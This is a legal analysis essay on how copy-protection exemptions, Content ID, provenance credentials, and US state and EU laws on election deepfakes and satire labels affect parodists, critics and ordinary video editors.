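Film professors got the first exemption for clips in 2006, and it covered only classroom compilations made from discs in their own department's library. Makers of documentaries and noncommercial remix videos got theirs in 2010, ten years after the ban on breaking copy protection took effect. Exemptions for clips from Blu-ray discs and streams followed in 2015.

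The current rule, in force since 28 October 2024, lets people decrypt lawfully acquired films to use short portions for criticism or comment (Library of Congress, 2024). The clips can be used in documentaries, noncommercial videos and nonfiction e-books with embedded media. Other films can use them for parody or for their historical or biographical significance. A related exemption lets teachers and students use clips for criticism, teaching and scholarship, including film study. In most cases, a person must reasonably believe that screen-capture software would not give good enough quality.

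The exemption fits a critic who makes unpaid video essays well. A critic who earns a living from advertising has a harder time, because the clause for online video requires the video to be noncommercial, and the critic would have to argue that the essay is a documentary. If the comedian wants the encrypted footage only as raw material, she would also need to show that her joke counts as criticism or comment.

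An exemption also excuses only the person who circumvents the copy protection. Under the text reproduced in *Copyright Law of the United States*, it is not a defence to the ban on circumvention tools, so a film teacher may lawfully decrypt a disc, but nobody may lawfully sell her the software to do it.

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and on 28 October proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew meaningful opposition (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The exemptions for remix, criticism and film study therefore look safe for another term. The first comments on new or expanded exemptions are due on 7 December, and the last on 22 March 2027.

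Renewing an exemption has become much easier. In 2024 the Librarian adopted all the exemptions the Register of Copyrights recommended, more than two dozen according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). But an exemption for a new kind of reuse still has to wait for the next cycle, needs people willing to assemble legal arguments and evidence, and must survive any opposition.

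### How much reuse did DRM prevent?

Nobody seems to have counted the parodies, remixes or critical videos that DRM prevented, and the nearest studies measure something else.

In 2009 the legal scholar Patricia Akester published interviews with British organisations and individuals who used copyright works or deployed DRM. She concluded that DRM was obstructing some lawful uses. Interviews can show that this happens, but not how often.

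Laurina Zhang (2018) had a much better design, but she studied sales, not reuse. The four major record labels dropped DRM from their music at different times, so she could compare albums with and without it. Dropping DRM raised digital sales by about 10% on average and by about 30% for lower-selling albums, while top sellers gained nothing. This suggests that DRM put off some ordinary customers, especially for obscure music.

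Abhishek Nagaraj (2018) measured how copyright, rather than locks, affected reuse. Google had scanned old issues of the magazine *Baseball Digest*, some still in copyright and some not, and he tracked how Wikipedia editors used them. Copyright sharply reduced reuse, more for images than for text, and cut traffic to the affected pages by about 20%. A lock on top of copyright would plausibly reduce reuse further, but his data can't be used to estimate by how much.

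Online remix grew enormously during the same years, partly because decryption software stayed easy to find. I suspect the locks mostly deterred people with something to lose, such as universities and documentary makers who needed insurance, which is consistent with who asked for exemptions. Because the size of the DRM effect is unknown, it would be a mistake to argue that provenance will suppress transformation because DRM did.

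### Automated copyright claims

Platforms' copyright filters are much better documented. They developed alongside the DMCA's takedown process, in which a copyright owner sends a notice and the platform removes the material.

Stephanie Lenz tested that process in Lenz v. Universal. In 2007 she posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy", and Universal had YouTube take it down. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled in 2015 that an owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that a sincere belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if it is unreasonable. The first version of the opinion suggested that computer algorithms might be an acceptable way to consider fair use, but the judges deleted that passage in 2016. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018.

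Most copyright enforcement on YouTube happens outside this rule, through a private system called Content ID. A copyright owner supplies a reference copy, and software compares its fingerprint with every upload. The owner chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, take their advertising revenue or only track their audience.

YouTube processed 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Only 4,454 rightsholders made them. Uploaders disputed about 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes, which is roughly 8.7 million, or 0.35% of all claims. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. In the last stage, the rightsholder must sue or the video is restored. Of the 10,698 claims that reached it, fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit.

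Commentators disagree about whether such figures show overblocking. When YouTube first published them, Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took them as proof that overblocking is real. Wolters Kluwer's later commentary, *YouTube's Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)*, found that they did not substantiate overblocking, but acknowledged that even the best detection leaves some users' rights unprotected.

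Keller is right that errors run into the millions, but we can't calculate an error rate from these figures. Uploaders usually win a dispute because the claimant withdrew or let 30 days pass without replying, which some claimants may do for reasons unrelated to the merits. An undisputed claim may be correct, or the uploader may have given up. YouTube data show that uploaders appealed only 6% of the disputes they lost in the second half of 2023, which suggests that giving up may be common.

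The same YouTube report describes a news channel that submitted a programme containing public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against everyone else using the footage, including NASA. The broadcaster in our example could do the same to the critic by accident. The report also mentions companies that try to stifle criticism of their products, mainly through the public takedown form.

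The effect of a match on a parodist depends on what the owner does with it. TorrentFreak reports that owners chose to take the revenue in over 90% of 2025 claims, so most of the videos stayed up, but their makers lost income on work that may have owed the owners nothing. In a white paper, the digital rights group EFF argued that such filters stop expression that copyright law allows and lead to unfair shakedowns of creators. For topical satire, delay can be as bad as a block, because a joke about this week's press conference has little point in 30 days. YouTube has shortened the wait for some blocked videos by letting their makers go straight to an appeal, which the claimant must answer within seven days.

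Independent evidence suggests that better software would solve only part of the problem. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. They judged the matching technology advanced but criticized the institutional arrangements around it. They tested music, so the study does not show how the system treats spoken parody or news excerpts.

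YouTube has since extended this claims system beyond copyright. People can now make claims against AI imitations of themselves (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). A successful claim blocks the video, with no option to leave it up and share the revenue. The comedian's imitation of the minister could draw such a claim, which may leave her worse off than a copyright claim would.

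### The EU's condition for filters

*Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (Homar, 2023) describes the EU as the leader in legislating on upload filters, both in requiring platforms to stop infringing uploads and in trying to limit the damage. Poland asked the Court of Justice to strike down the main filtering duty, arguing that platforms could not comply without blocking lawful speech. On 26 April 2022, the court upheld the duty but attached conditions (case C-401/19).

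A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones is incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms need not block material if they would have to make their own legal assessment to know that it infringes. They only have to make their best efforts against infringement, but they must succeed in keeping lawful uploads available.

Parody is the obvious case in which software cannot tell lawful reuse from unlawful, because a comedian's dub matches the fingerprint of the original report either way. A manifest doesn't show whether the dub is lawful either. The ruling covers only copyright filters, but if an EU law forced platforms to block media with broken credentials, its opponents could make much the same argument.

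### Does provenance work like a lock?

Under section 1201, a measure controls access to a work if people ordinarily need a key or process, applied with the owner's authority, to get at it. Nobody needs a manifest to play a video, so deleting one does not circumvent an access control, and the ban on circumvention tools does not cover software that drops manifests. Leonard Rosenthol, who chaired C2PA, also contrasts provenance with copy protection. He compared AI detection to the copy-protection wars of the 1980s, which he called unwinnable, and said provenance only requires people to state facts.

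Critics accept most of this but worry about platforms. Levy (2026), in *Why C2PA is the Muzzle of Freedom*, concedes that C2PA "is not DRM in the strict sense", but expects platforms to use broken or missing records to downrank reaction videos and critical essays. His company sells DRM and a competing kind of watermark, so he has a reason to disparage the standard, and he cites no platform that penalises missing credentials. His proposed remedies are still sensible, especially a way for uploaders to signal fair use.

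yumechi.jp's *A Critical Look at C2PA*, by an independent developer, finds the resemblance to DRM in the signing tools, because both depend on a secret that the program's own user cannot get at. That is the problem that makes it hard for open-source editors to earn a "Trusted" result, and I find it the most convincing part of the analogy. It concerns who can be trusted, however, and does not prevent anyone from drawing or publishing.

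Some of the people building these systems want them to manage rights. In *The Paper Trail*, a September 2024 conference panel with Bulger, Gonzalez Thomas and colleagues, Rosenthol described a stack with provenance at the base and ownership, usage rights and payment above it. He also expected someone scrolling through a feed to treat an item with a credential differently from one without. Another panellist, Will Kreth, described a video of President Biden in which someone had replaced the voice, and suggested that missing provenance data could indicate "not a legitimate or consent-based usage". The comedian's dub does the same thing with a different politician. Parody does not need consent, so a system that equated legitimacy with consent would wrongly treat her dub as illegitimate.

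Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, fears that platforms will start treating the presence or absence of a mark as evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful. She cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform had yet started to filter content by watermark, as opposed to labelling it. Meta's December rule moves some way towards such filtering, because it limits the reach of unlabelled AI media, which marks in a file can help to identify.

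If a platform did penalise missing credentials, the result could be worse than Content ID in two ways. A fingerprint match at least means that a video probably contains someone's work, whereas a missing manifest is evidence of almost nothing. Also, most uploaders who win Content ID disputes do so because the claimant backs down or doesn't respond. A missing manifest has no claimant, so the platform would have to judge every appeal itself, and the expense might lead it to offer no real appeal.

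### Removing provenance data under section 1202

Section 1202, which protects copyright management information, is the part of US copyright law that fits provenance best. This information includes a work's title, its author and owner, the terms for using it, and numbers or links that refer to such details. A manifest that names the broadcaster probably qualifies, and a watermark that leads to one might too. It is less clear whether a manifest that names only an editing program does.

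As published by the U.S. Copyright Office, the ban on removing copyright management information has two knowledge requirements. The person must intentionally remove or alter the information, or distribute it or the work knowing that someone did so without authority. The person must also know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that this will induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

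The second requirement decided Stevens v. CoreLogic (2018). CoreLogic sold software to property listing services, and the software dropped the metadata from photographs when it resized them. Two photographers sued and lost in the federal appeals court in San Francisco because they had no evidence that CoreLogic knew, or should have known, that this would lead to infringement. They would have needed specific evidence, such as a past pattern of infringement, rather than the mere possibility that someone might copy a photograph with no name on it. They had also never used the metadata to catch infringers.

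Mango v. BuzzFeed (2020) concerned a BuzzFeed journalist who used Gregory Mango's photograph without a licence and replaced his credit with another name. BuzzFeed argued that it had no reason to expect anyone else to infringe. The appeals court in New York held it liable anyway, because a false credit can conceal the publisher's own infringement.

Together these cases are fairly favorable to lawful transformation. If a critic's excerpt is fair use, the critic is not infringing, so losing the manifest conceals no infringement. Trial judges have also disagreed about whether section 1202 applies when the new work is not an identical copy, which gives a remixer another argument. But the critic may not know whether the excerpt is fair use until a judge decides, and the prospect of paying $25,000 for a deleted credit could encourage the critic to settle.

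### California's rule for platforms

California has gone further than Congress in protecting provenance data itself. Its AI Transparency Act took effect for large AI providers on 2 August 2026, and its duties for large platforms begin on 1 January 2027. From that date, a platform may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible. It must also look for such data, let users inspect it, and tell them when it reliably shows that a camera captured an item or that AI made or substantially altered it. The platform duties apply above two million monthly users. The one million that Edwards gives is the threshold for AI providers.

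The Act's wording avoids some of the harms that critics predicted. Its rule against stripping covers only "system" provenance data, which describes the tool and cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, so a platform may still delete a filmmaker's name. The rule binds only platforms, so a person who removes a manifest before uploading a file does not violate it. The Act also does not require platforms to demote anything.

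The Act could help the critic a little, because viewers could more easily trace a signed report that kept its manifest on a platform. But the phrase "technically feasible" gives platforms plenty of discretion, since recompressing a video breaks its hard binding even if the manifest survives. The Act also does not stop platforms from penalising files that arrive with no provenance record.

The main proposal in Congress is the Senate's COPIED Act, which Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced in July 2024 and reintroduced in April 2025. It would forbid anyone to remove or tamper with provenance information to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. This condition would protect most individual editors, much as the second knowledge requirement does in section 1202. Large platforms would face a stricter ban, with an exception for security research. The bill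 lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both houses pass it first.

### Are ordinary editors and archives at risk?

A volunteer whose captioning program silently drops the manifest faces almost no legal risk. The volunteer has not broken a digital lock, did not intend to remove anything, and has no reason to expect that the captions will help anyone infringe. Deliberate removal is riskier, but a human rights group that deletes a witness's name to protect the witness is not concealing infringement.

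An archive that converts the signed report to a new format is in a similar position, and has an extra protection. If a nonprofit library or archive proves that it was not aware, and had no reason to believe, that it was violating section 1201 or 1202, the court must waive damages. By contrast, an archive that must decrypt a disc before copying it needs an exemption.

The people most exposed to legal liability are those in BuzzFeed's position, such as someone who crops out a photographer's credit, deletes the manifest and posts the picture without permission. For everyone else, contracts may matter more than statutes. Edwards notes that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid users to bypass its "protective measures", which the company could read as covering its watermarks. She doubts that the company would sue anyone, but it could suspend an account without going to court.

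## Can a US state require satire to carry a label?

A state that orders satirists to put a label on the screen regulates them more directly than copyright law or a platform's contract does. California did this in 2024 for election satire made with digital tools, and a federal judge blocked the law in August 2025. A judge in Hawaii rejected a similar law five months later. Both are trial judges, so other courts need not follow them, but no federal court seems to have upheld a law requiring a visible label on political satire.

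### The Harris video and the law that followed

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day without repeating the word in his caption, and it gained over 100 million views. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks.

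He signed two on 17 September. Kohls's lawyers sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who wanted to post AI images of Donald Trump's arrest, later joined the case.

AB 2839, the bill that mattered most to satirists, applied to anyone who posted election media. It covered "materially deceptive" media, meaning sound or pictures intentionally created or altered by digital means so that a reasonable person would mistake them for an authentic record. The bill banned maliciously distributing such media if it showed a candidate saying or doing something they had not said or done and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Similar bans protected election officials, elected officials and voting equipment.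 The bans began 120 days before an election, and some lasted until 60 days after it. Any recipient could sue for damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only reposted the media.

The ban exempted satire only if it carried a notice that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Kohls's lawyers say that the legislature replaced a full exemption for satire with this requirement, and that the notice would not fit on his videos.

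If the minister in the comedian's dubbed video had been running for governor of California, the comedian would have had to cover much of the picture with the notice or risk a lawsuit from any viewer.

### Three kinds of discrimination

When a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, American judges apply strict scrutiny. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would achieve it. Most laws fail this test. Judge John Mendez's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, explains why strict scrutiny applied to AB 2839 and why the law failed.

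He found that the law discriminated by content because it applied only to false depictions of certain subjects, such as candidates and ballots. It also discriminated by viewpoint, since it would have allowed a fabricated clip of a candidate rescuing a child but not one of the same candidate kicking a dog. It discriminated by speaker because candidates could post fabrications of themselves with a disclaimer, and broadcasters and websites, unlike Kohls, were exempt from damages.

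California compared its law to the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez replied that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and was harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only a reasonable likelihood of harm. AB 2839 also let almost anyone sue, not just the injured person as in defamation law. Mendez also relied on United States v. Alvarez (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and held that even deliberate lies can have constitutional protection.

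The finding of viewpoint discrimination is probably the easiest part of the ruling to attack, because defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods and courts do not call that viewpoint discrimination. The objection to letting any viewer sue is much stronger, since a candidate's supporters could have used lawsuits to wear down a satirist whose jokes they disliked.

### A compelling interest, and jokes that fooled people

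Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited the automated calls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged people not to vote. He also credited testimony from the state's expert that political deepfakes can change how people vote and whether they trust the result.

The research behind that testimony is thin. Bursch, Scruggs and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee*, quote California's expert as conceding that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is "limited". The plaintiffs' expert, Christopher Lucas, concluded that the effects on beliefs and trust were small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. The lawyers chose these passages to suit their clients' case, but California's expert did make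 the concession. Mendez's finding still helps the next state that tries to require a label, because that state can cite his opinion for half of the strict scrutiny test and concentrate on drafting a narrower law.

California also argued that the law did not apply to the plaintiffs, since a parody does not claim to be an authentic record. Mendez rejected this argument because ordinary people had taken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real. The state itself had said earlier in the case that a voter could have believed the Harris video. This finding is the best evidence that a label would do some good, but it also meant that the law applied to the satirists, so they could challenge it.

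The Bee's written satire causes similar confusion. Bursch and colleagues write that Snopes consulted 15 sources about the headline "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before finding the story baseless, and only later classified it as satire.

Mendez also held the law unconstitutionally vague under the Fourteenth Amendment. People must be able to tell in advance what a law forbids, but whether a video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. His example was a satirical clip in which a candidate calls for open borders, which might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. At the hearing he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, and the lawyer would not say, even though that video had prompted the governor's promise.

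### Compelled speech and the joke

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The Supreme Court held in 1943 that schools could not force pupils to salute the flag, and it later extended this protection to statements of fact. In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), it struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money went to charity. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), it rejected a California rule that made unlicensed pregnancy centres disclose their status in their advertisements. The Court gave the example of a "Choose Life" billboard, which would have had to carry a 29-word official notice in as many as 13 languages.

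Courts are more lenient in two areas. A government may require sellers to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, unless the duty is unjustified or unduly burdensome. It may also require political advertisements to name who paid for them. Judges review these disclaimer rules under exacting scrutiny, which is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. In Citizens United (2010), the Supreme Court upheld such disclaimers while striking down limits on campaign spending.

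California argued that the satire notice was like a campaign disclaimer. The comparison has some merit, because both give voters a fact that helps them judge an election message, and neither prevents the message from appearing. Mendez answered that satirists work in a creative setting, where they, not the government, should decide what to say and how. He also relied on a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that applies strict scrutiny even to pure transparency rules if they compel noncommercial speech.

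The notice would also have failed a less strict test because of its size. Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," and noted that California's notice would often fill the entire screen. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit had rejected a San Francisco health warning that would have filled 20% of an advertisement for sugary drinks.

Kohls cited case law for his claim that a label ruins the joke. There is little else to cite, because the satire-label experiment by Garrett and colleagues measured belief and sharing but not amusement. His own video shows that a label need not ruin a joke, since he put "parody" in the title and it still went viral. He objected to a notice in the state's words that would have covered the picture. A short label beside a video would intrude much less.

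### Why a smaller label did not save the law

California asked Mendez to strike out the font-size rule and keep the rest of the satire notice, but he refused. With the general ban gone, only satirists and candidates who posted media of themselves would have had to label their work. Somebody who fabricated a realistic video to deceive voters would have needed no label. Lawyers call such a law underinclusive because it leaves out the conduct that contributes most to the problem, and judges take this as a sign that the law does not serve its stated purpose.

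The reasoning depends on what would have remained of this particular statute. Mendez contrasted that remainder with a rule requiring a label on materially deceptive content in general, and he did not decide whether the broader rule would be lawful. Under his view of compelled speech, it would still face strict scrutiny, so the state would have to show that fact-checking and public education would be less effective.

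### The case for California's law

The fullest defence of AB 2839 came from outside the government, in Butler and Kortz's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center*. They wrote it for EPIC, a research centre that often opposes restrictions on online speech.

They argued that Mendez should not strike down the whole statute because of a few satirical videos. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court required anyone who challenges an entire law under the First Amendment to show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The legislature had passed AB 2839 by 32 votes to 6 and 63 to 8, but nobody had enforced it, so any such comparison was guesswork. Satirists could still have challenged its use against their own work, and EPIC took no position on that part of the case.

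Butler and Kortz also thought that the plaintiffs compared the law with the wrong things. A fake video of an election official announcing the wrong polling date resembles impersonating an official, which states may punish. A fake endorsement resembles taking someone's name for one's own advantage. In 1941, an Oregon court held a business liable for signing a man's name to a letter that urged a veto. AB 2839 also borrowed the safeguards that protect speech about public figures in such cases, requiring anyone who sued to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the defendant knew the media was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

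Their best argument was that the usual remedy for lies, other people telling the truth, may not work against deepfakes. In Alvarez, the government could publish a list of medal winners so that anyone could check a boast, but there is no list of everything a candidate has ever said. Butler and Kortz cite an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people could not detect deepfakes but believed that they could. A correction may also arrive after the vote, or never reach the people who saw the fake.

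Signed recordings could fill part of this gap. If a campaign signed and published footage of every speech, anyone could check whether a disputed line appeared in a given speech, but they could not rule out that the candidate had said it elsewhere.

Mendez answered the argument about facial challenges by holding that a law which discriminates by viewpoint does so every time it is applied, so he did not need to compare its valid and invalid applications. As a point against the state, he also quoted an admission in EPIC's brief that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than existing law. But Butler and Kortz had written only that the law was broader "in some ways", such as who could sue, than the rule against misusing someone's likeness.

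On corrections, Mendez relied on the plaintiffs' expert John Ayers, who described X's Community Notes and the chatbot Grok as fact-checking tools that already work at scale. Musk's companies make both, and X was a plaintiff in the combined litigation. People's use of these tools does not show that corrections reach voters in time. But California had to prove that less restrictive measures would fail, and Mendez found that it had not seriously explored any.

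### The narrower laws Mendez suggested

Butler and Kortz asked the judge to tell legislatures what they could lawfully enact. He did so, though he did not promise to uphold any of it:

- **Actual harm to voting.** A law could cover only false speech that really causes interference with voters, coercion or intimidation.
- **False facts about procedure.** A law could cover provably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting.
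- **Fewer people who can sue.** Only candidates whom unprotected false speech has actually harmed could bring a case, as in defamation.
- **Help for counter-speech.** The state could run education campaigns about AI, set up committees on deceptive election content, or encourage fact-checking.

He added that defamation, privacy and copyright law already give people remedies against damaging fakes.

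None of these would affect the comedian unless her dub were defamatory, which is unlikely if viewers can tell that she invented the speech. The New Hampshire calls are a better target, although a state limited to actual harm would have to show that someone stayed at home because of them. The hard case is a realistic video, released the night before an election, in which a candidate confesses to a crime. It contains no false statement about voting, and the candidate could win a defamation suit only long after losing the election. AB 2839 would have covered that video. There is good reason to regret Mendez's ruling if such fakes are likely and corrections come too late, and good reason to welcome it if politicians would mostly use the law against critics.

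Mendez's order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the Bee and Rickert, but not against anyone else. Another satirist would have to bring a new case, though she could expect the same court to apply the same reasoning.

### AB 2655 and the platforms

The other bill, AB 2655, regulated platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election media, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label the item within 72 hours if the law covered it. The law fully exempted satire but did not define it.

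Mendez ruled on 5 August 2025 that section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act overrides AB 2655, as the two sides recorded in their *Joint Stipulation Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025). Section 230 forbids states to treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. According to *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's work, and that adding a label resembles editing because it changes how the post appears. He also found that the reporting system existed only to serve the removal and labeling duties, and that it conflicted with a part of section 230 that protects tools for filtering content.

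California replies that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial choice, so it does not regulate them as publishers. The platforms answer that section 230 prevents states from taking that choice away. The platforms' argument is stronger, because on California's reading a state could avoid section 230 simply by leaving platforms no choice.

The practical objections are at least as persuasive as the legal ones. Rumble, a video site that also sued, receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and relies on people to review it. The law covered at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections, and reviewers would have needed to know what each had really said. Platforms could be sued for leaving up too much but faced no penalty for removing too much, so they would probably have removed a parody that someone reported.

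Kurtzberg and colleagues also describe a five-second clip of JD Vance that an account called Kamala HQ posted in August 2024. Vance says that Democrats want to call Republicans anti-union and that "sometimes the shoe fits", and the clip stops just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". The cut reversed his meaning without any AI. It is unclear whether AB 2655 covered the clip, and that uncertainty would have worried a critic who publishes honest short excerpts.

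California's appeal, No. 25-6138 in the Ninth Circuit, concerns only AB 2655. The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and the other side answered on 11 March. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Nothing in the answering briefs indicates that the state is contesting the decision on satire labels, which seems to stand for now.

The appeal could still affect satirists. Bursch and colleagues ask the judges to hold, as an alternative, that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. If the judges instead set aside the section 230 ruling, California's agreement not to enforce the law against online services ends, and the constitutional claims Mendez left undecided come back.

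### Hawaii, Montana, Minnesota and New Mexico

Hawaii's Act 191 applied to political advertising that used digital technology to show people saying or doing things they did not say or do. It banned distributing such media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The ban ran from February to the general election in even-numbered years. According to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026), a first offence could bring a $1,000 fine and 30 days in jail, and a second could bring a $2,000 fine and a year in jail.

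As in California, the media was lawful if it carried a label that stayed on screen throughout in the largest lettering. Hawaii also required media edited from existing material to cite the original sources, which amounted to a provenance rule for satirists. The comedian could have met it with a line of text naming the broadcaster's report, a lighter burden than the label. An ingredient entry in a manifest might not have been enough, because the Act required the citation to direct the viewer to the source.

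The Babylon Bee challenged the Act, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on 30 January 2026 (*Babylon Bee v. Lopez*). Long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* show that she focused on whether the state had less restrictive alternatives. The state did not deny that it did, and argued only that they would work less well. Its own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly to the higher cost. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. Hawaii already had a law against false information about when and where to vote, one of the narrower rules Mendez had proposed.

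Park also found the Act vague because speakers had to guess what posed a "risk" of harm, and officials could guess differently. The state had argued that people mistook the Bee's headlines for real news. The Federalist's quotations from her opinion include the sentence Mendez wrote about killing the joke.

The two rulings are less independent than they look. Lawyers from Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, represented the Bee in both cases, and in both the experts disagreed in much the same way about whether deepfakes are too "sticky" for corrections to work. But the finding quoted by The Washington Times (2026) is that Act 191 discriminated by content and speaker. It does not mention viewpoint, so Park's decision does not seem to need the most disputable part of Mendez's. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute,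 calls Park's decision an important victory for satirical commentary.

The challenger in Montana was a political action committee accused of breaking the state's new deepfake law. Hansen reported in September 2026, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*, that Judge Susan Watters had ruled for the committee. Kohls and the Bee, by contrast, had sued before anyone enforced a law against them. Because the committee faced an actual accusation, the case weakens EPIC's complaint in California that judges are striking down statutes on the basis of hypothetical cases. But a committee that campaigns in elections is not necessarily a satirist, so the Montana decision bears more on election deepfakes in general than on satire.

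Kohls has done worse in Minnesota, which makes it a crime to spread certain election deepfakes and has no exemption for labelled ones. The law covers only fakes realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. The trial judge refused an injunction in January 2025, and the federal appeals court for that region upheld the refusal later that year. The courts held that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, which put them outside the law, and that Franson had waited too long. The trial judge also excluded a declaration by the state's misinformation expert because it cited articles an AI system had invented.

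Kohls could not challenge Minnesota's law because his voluntary label protected him from it, whereas California would not say whether the same sort of video was legal there. X Corp. separately sued over the Minnesota law in April 2025. New Mexico's law on deceptive media in campaign advertising has faced a challenge since August 2026.

California, Hawaii and Montana are all in the Ninth Circuit, so a First Amendment ruling in the AB 2655 appeal would bind the courts of all three. Minnesota and New Mexico are in other circuits, which could disagree, and such disagreements are a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

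### Credentials, hidden marks and platform rules

None of these decisions affects Content Credentials that people attach by choice, because those people have no one to sue.

It is less clear how courts would treat hidden marks that only software can read. California's AI Transparency Act makes large AI companies put such marks in what their tools produce. Viewers don't see the marks, so they don't spoil the joke or cover the picture. Because the duty falls on the company that sells the tool, a court might also treat the mark as a product disclosure and apply a less strict test. A dispute over another California law, which makes AI companies disclose what they trained their models on, hints at this. A trial judge refused a request by Musk's company xAI to block that law. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state is now defending the refusal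 on appeal by citing "an important governmental interest", a lower standard than the "compelling" one that strict scrutiny demands.

A hidden mark can still lead to a visible notice, because the same Act will soon require large platforms to tell users about AI-made items, including some parodies. A platform could object that the notice is a compelled label, or that section 230 overrides the duty, as Mendez held for AB 2655. The state could reply that the platform only passes on information already attached to the file and need not judge whether a politician really said something. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court seems to have considered them yet.

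Platforms have much more legal freedom than states to require labels. In Moody, the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about what to show in a feed as the platform's own expression, so a state that tried to forbid platforms' labelling rules might itself violate the First Amendment. Meta may therefore require a label on the comedian's realistic dub and limit its reach if she refuses, although California could not make her carry the notice in AB 2839.

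## How do the EU, India and China treat satire and ordinary editing?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required people who publish AI deepfakes in the course of their work to tell viewers that AI was involved, even when the deepfake is a joke. US federal judges would not let California and Hawaii require this kind of disclosure. The EU duty is lighter for obvious satire, and most ordinary editing falls outside Article 50. India's rules exempt good-faith editing but not satire, and China's have no express exemption for either.

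The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed interpretation of Article 50. The Commission approved the text on 20 July, just before the duties took effect, but postponed formal adoption until translations into all the EU's languages were ready (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. It does not appear to have ruled on Article 50 yet.

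### Toolmakers mark, publishers disclose

The Act calls a company that puts an AI system on the market a provider, and a person or organisation that uses the system professionally a deployer. A provider must ensure that software can recognise the system's images, sound, video and text as AI-made or AI-altered. A deployer must tell the audience about a deepfake in a way that people notice without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark does not count as disclosure. In the opening example, the company behind the voice-cloning program must mark the audio, and the comedian must tell the audience that it is a deepfake.

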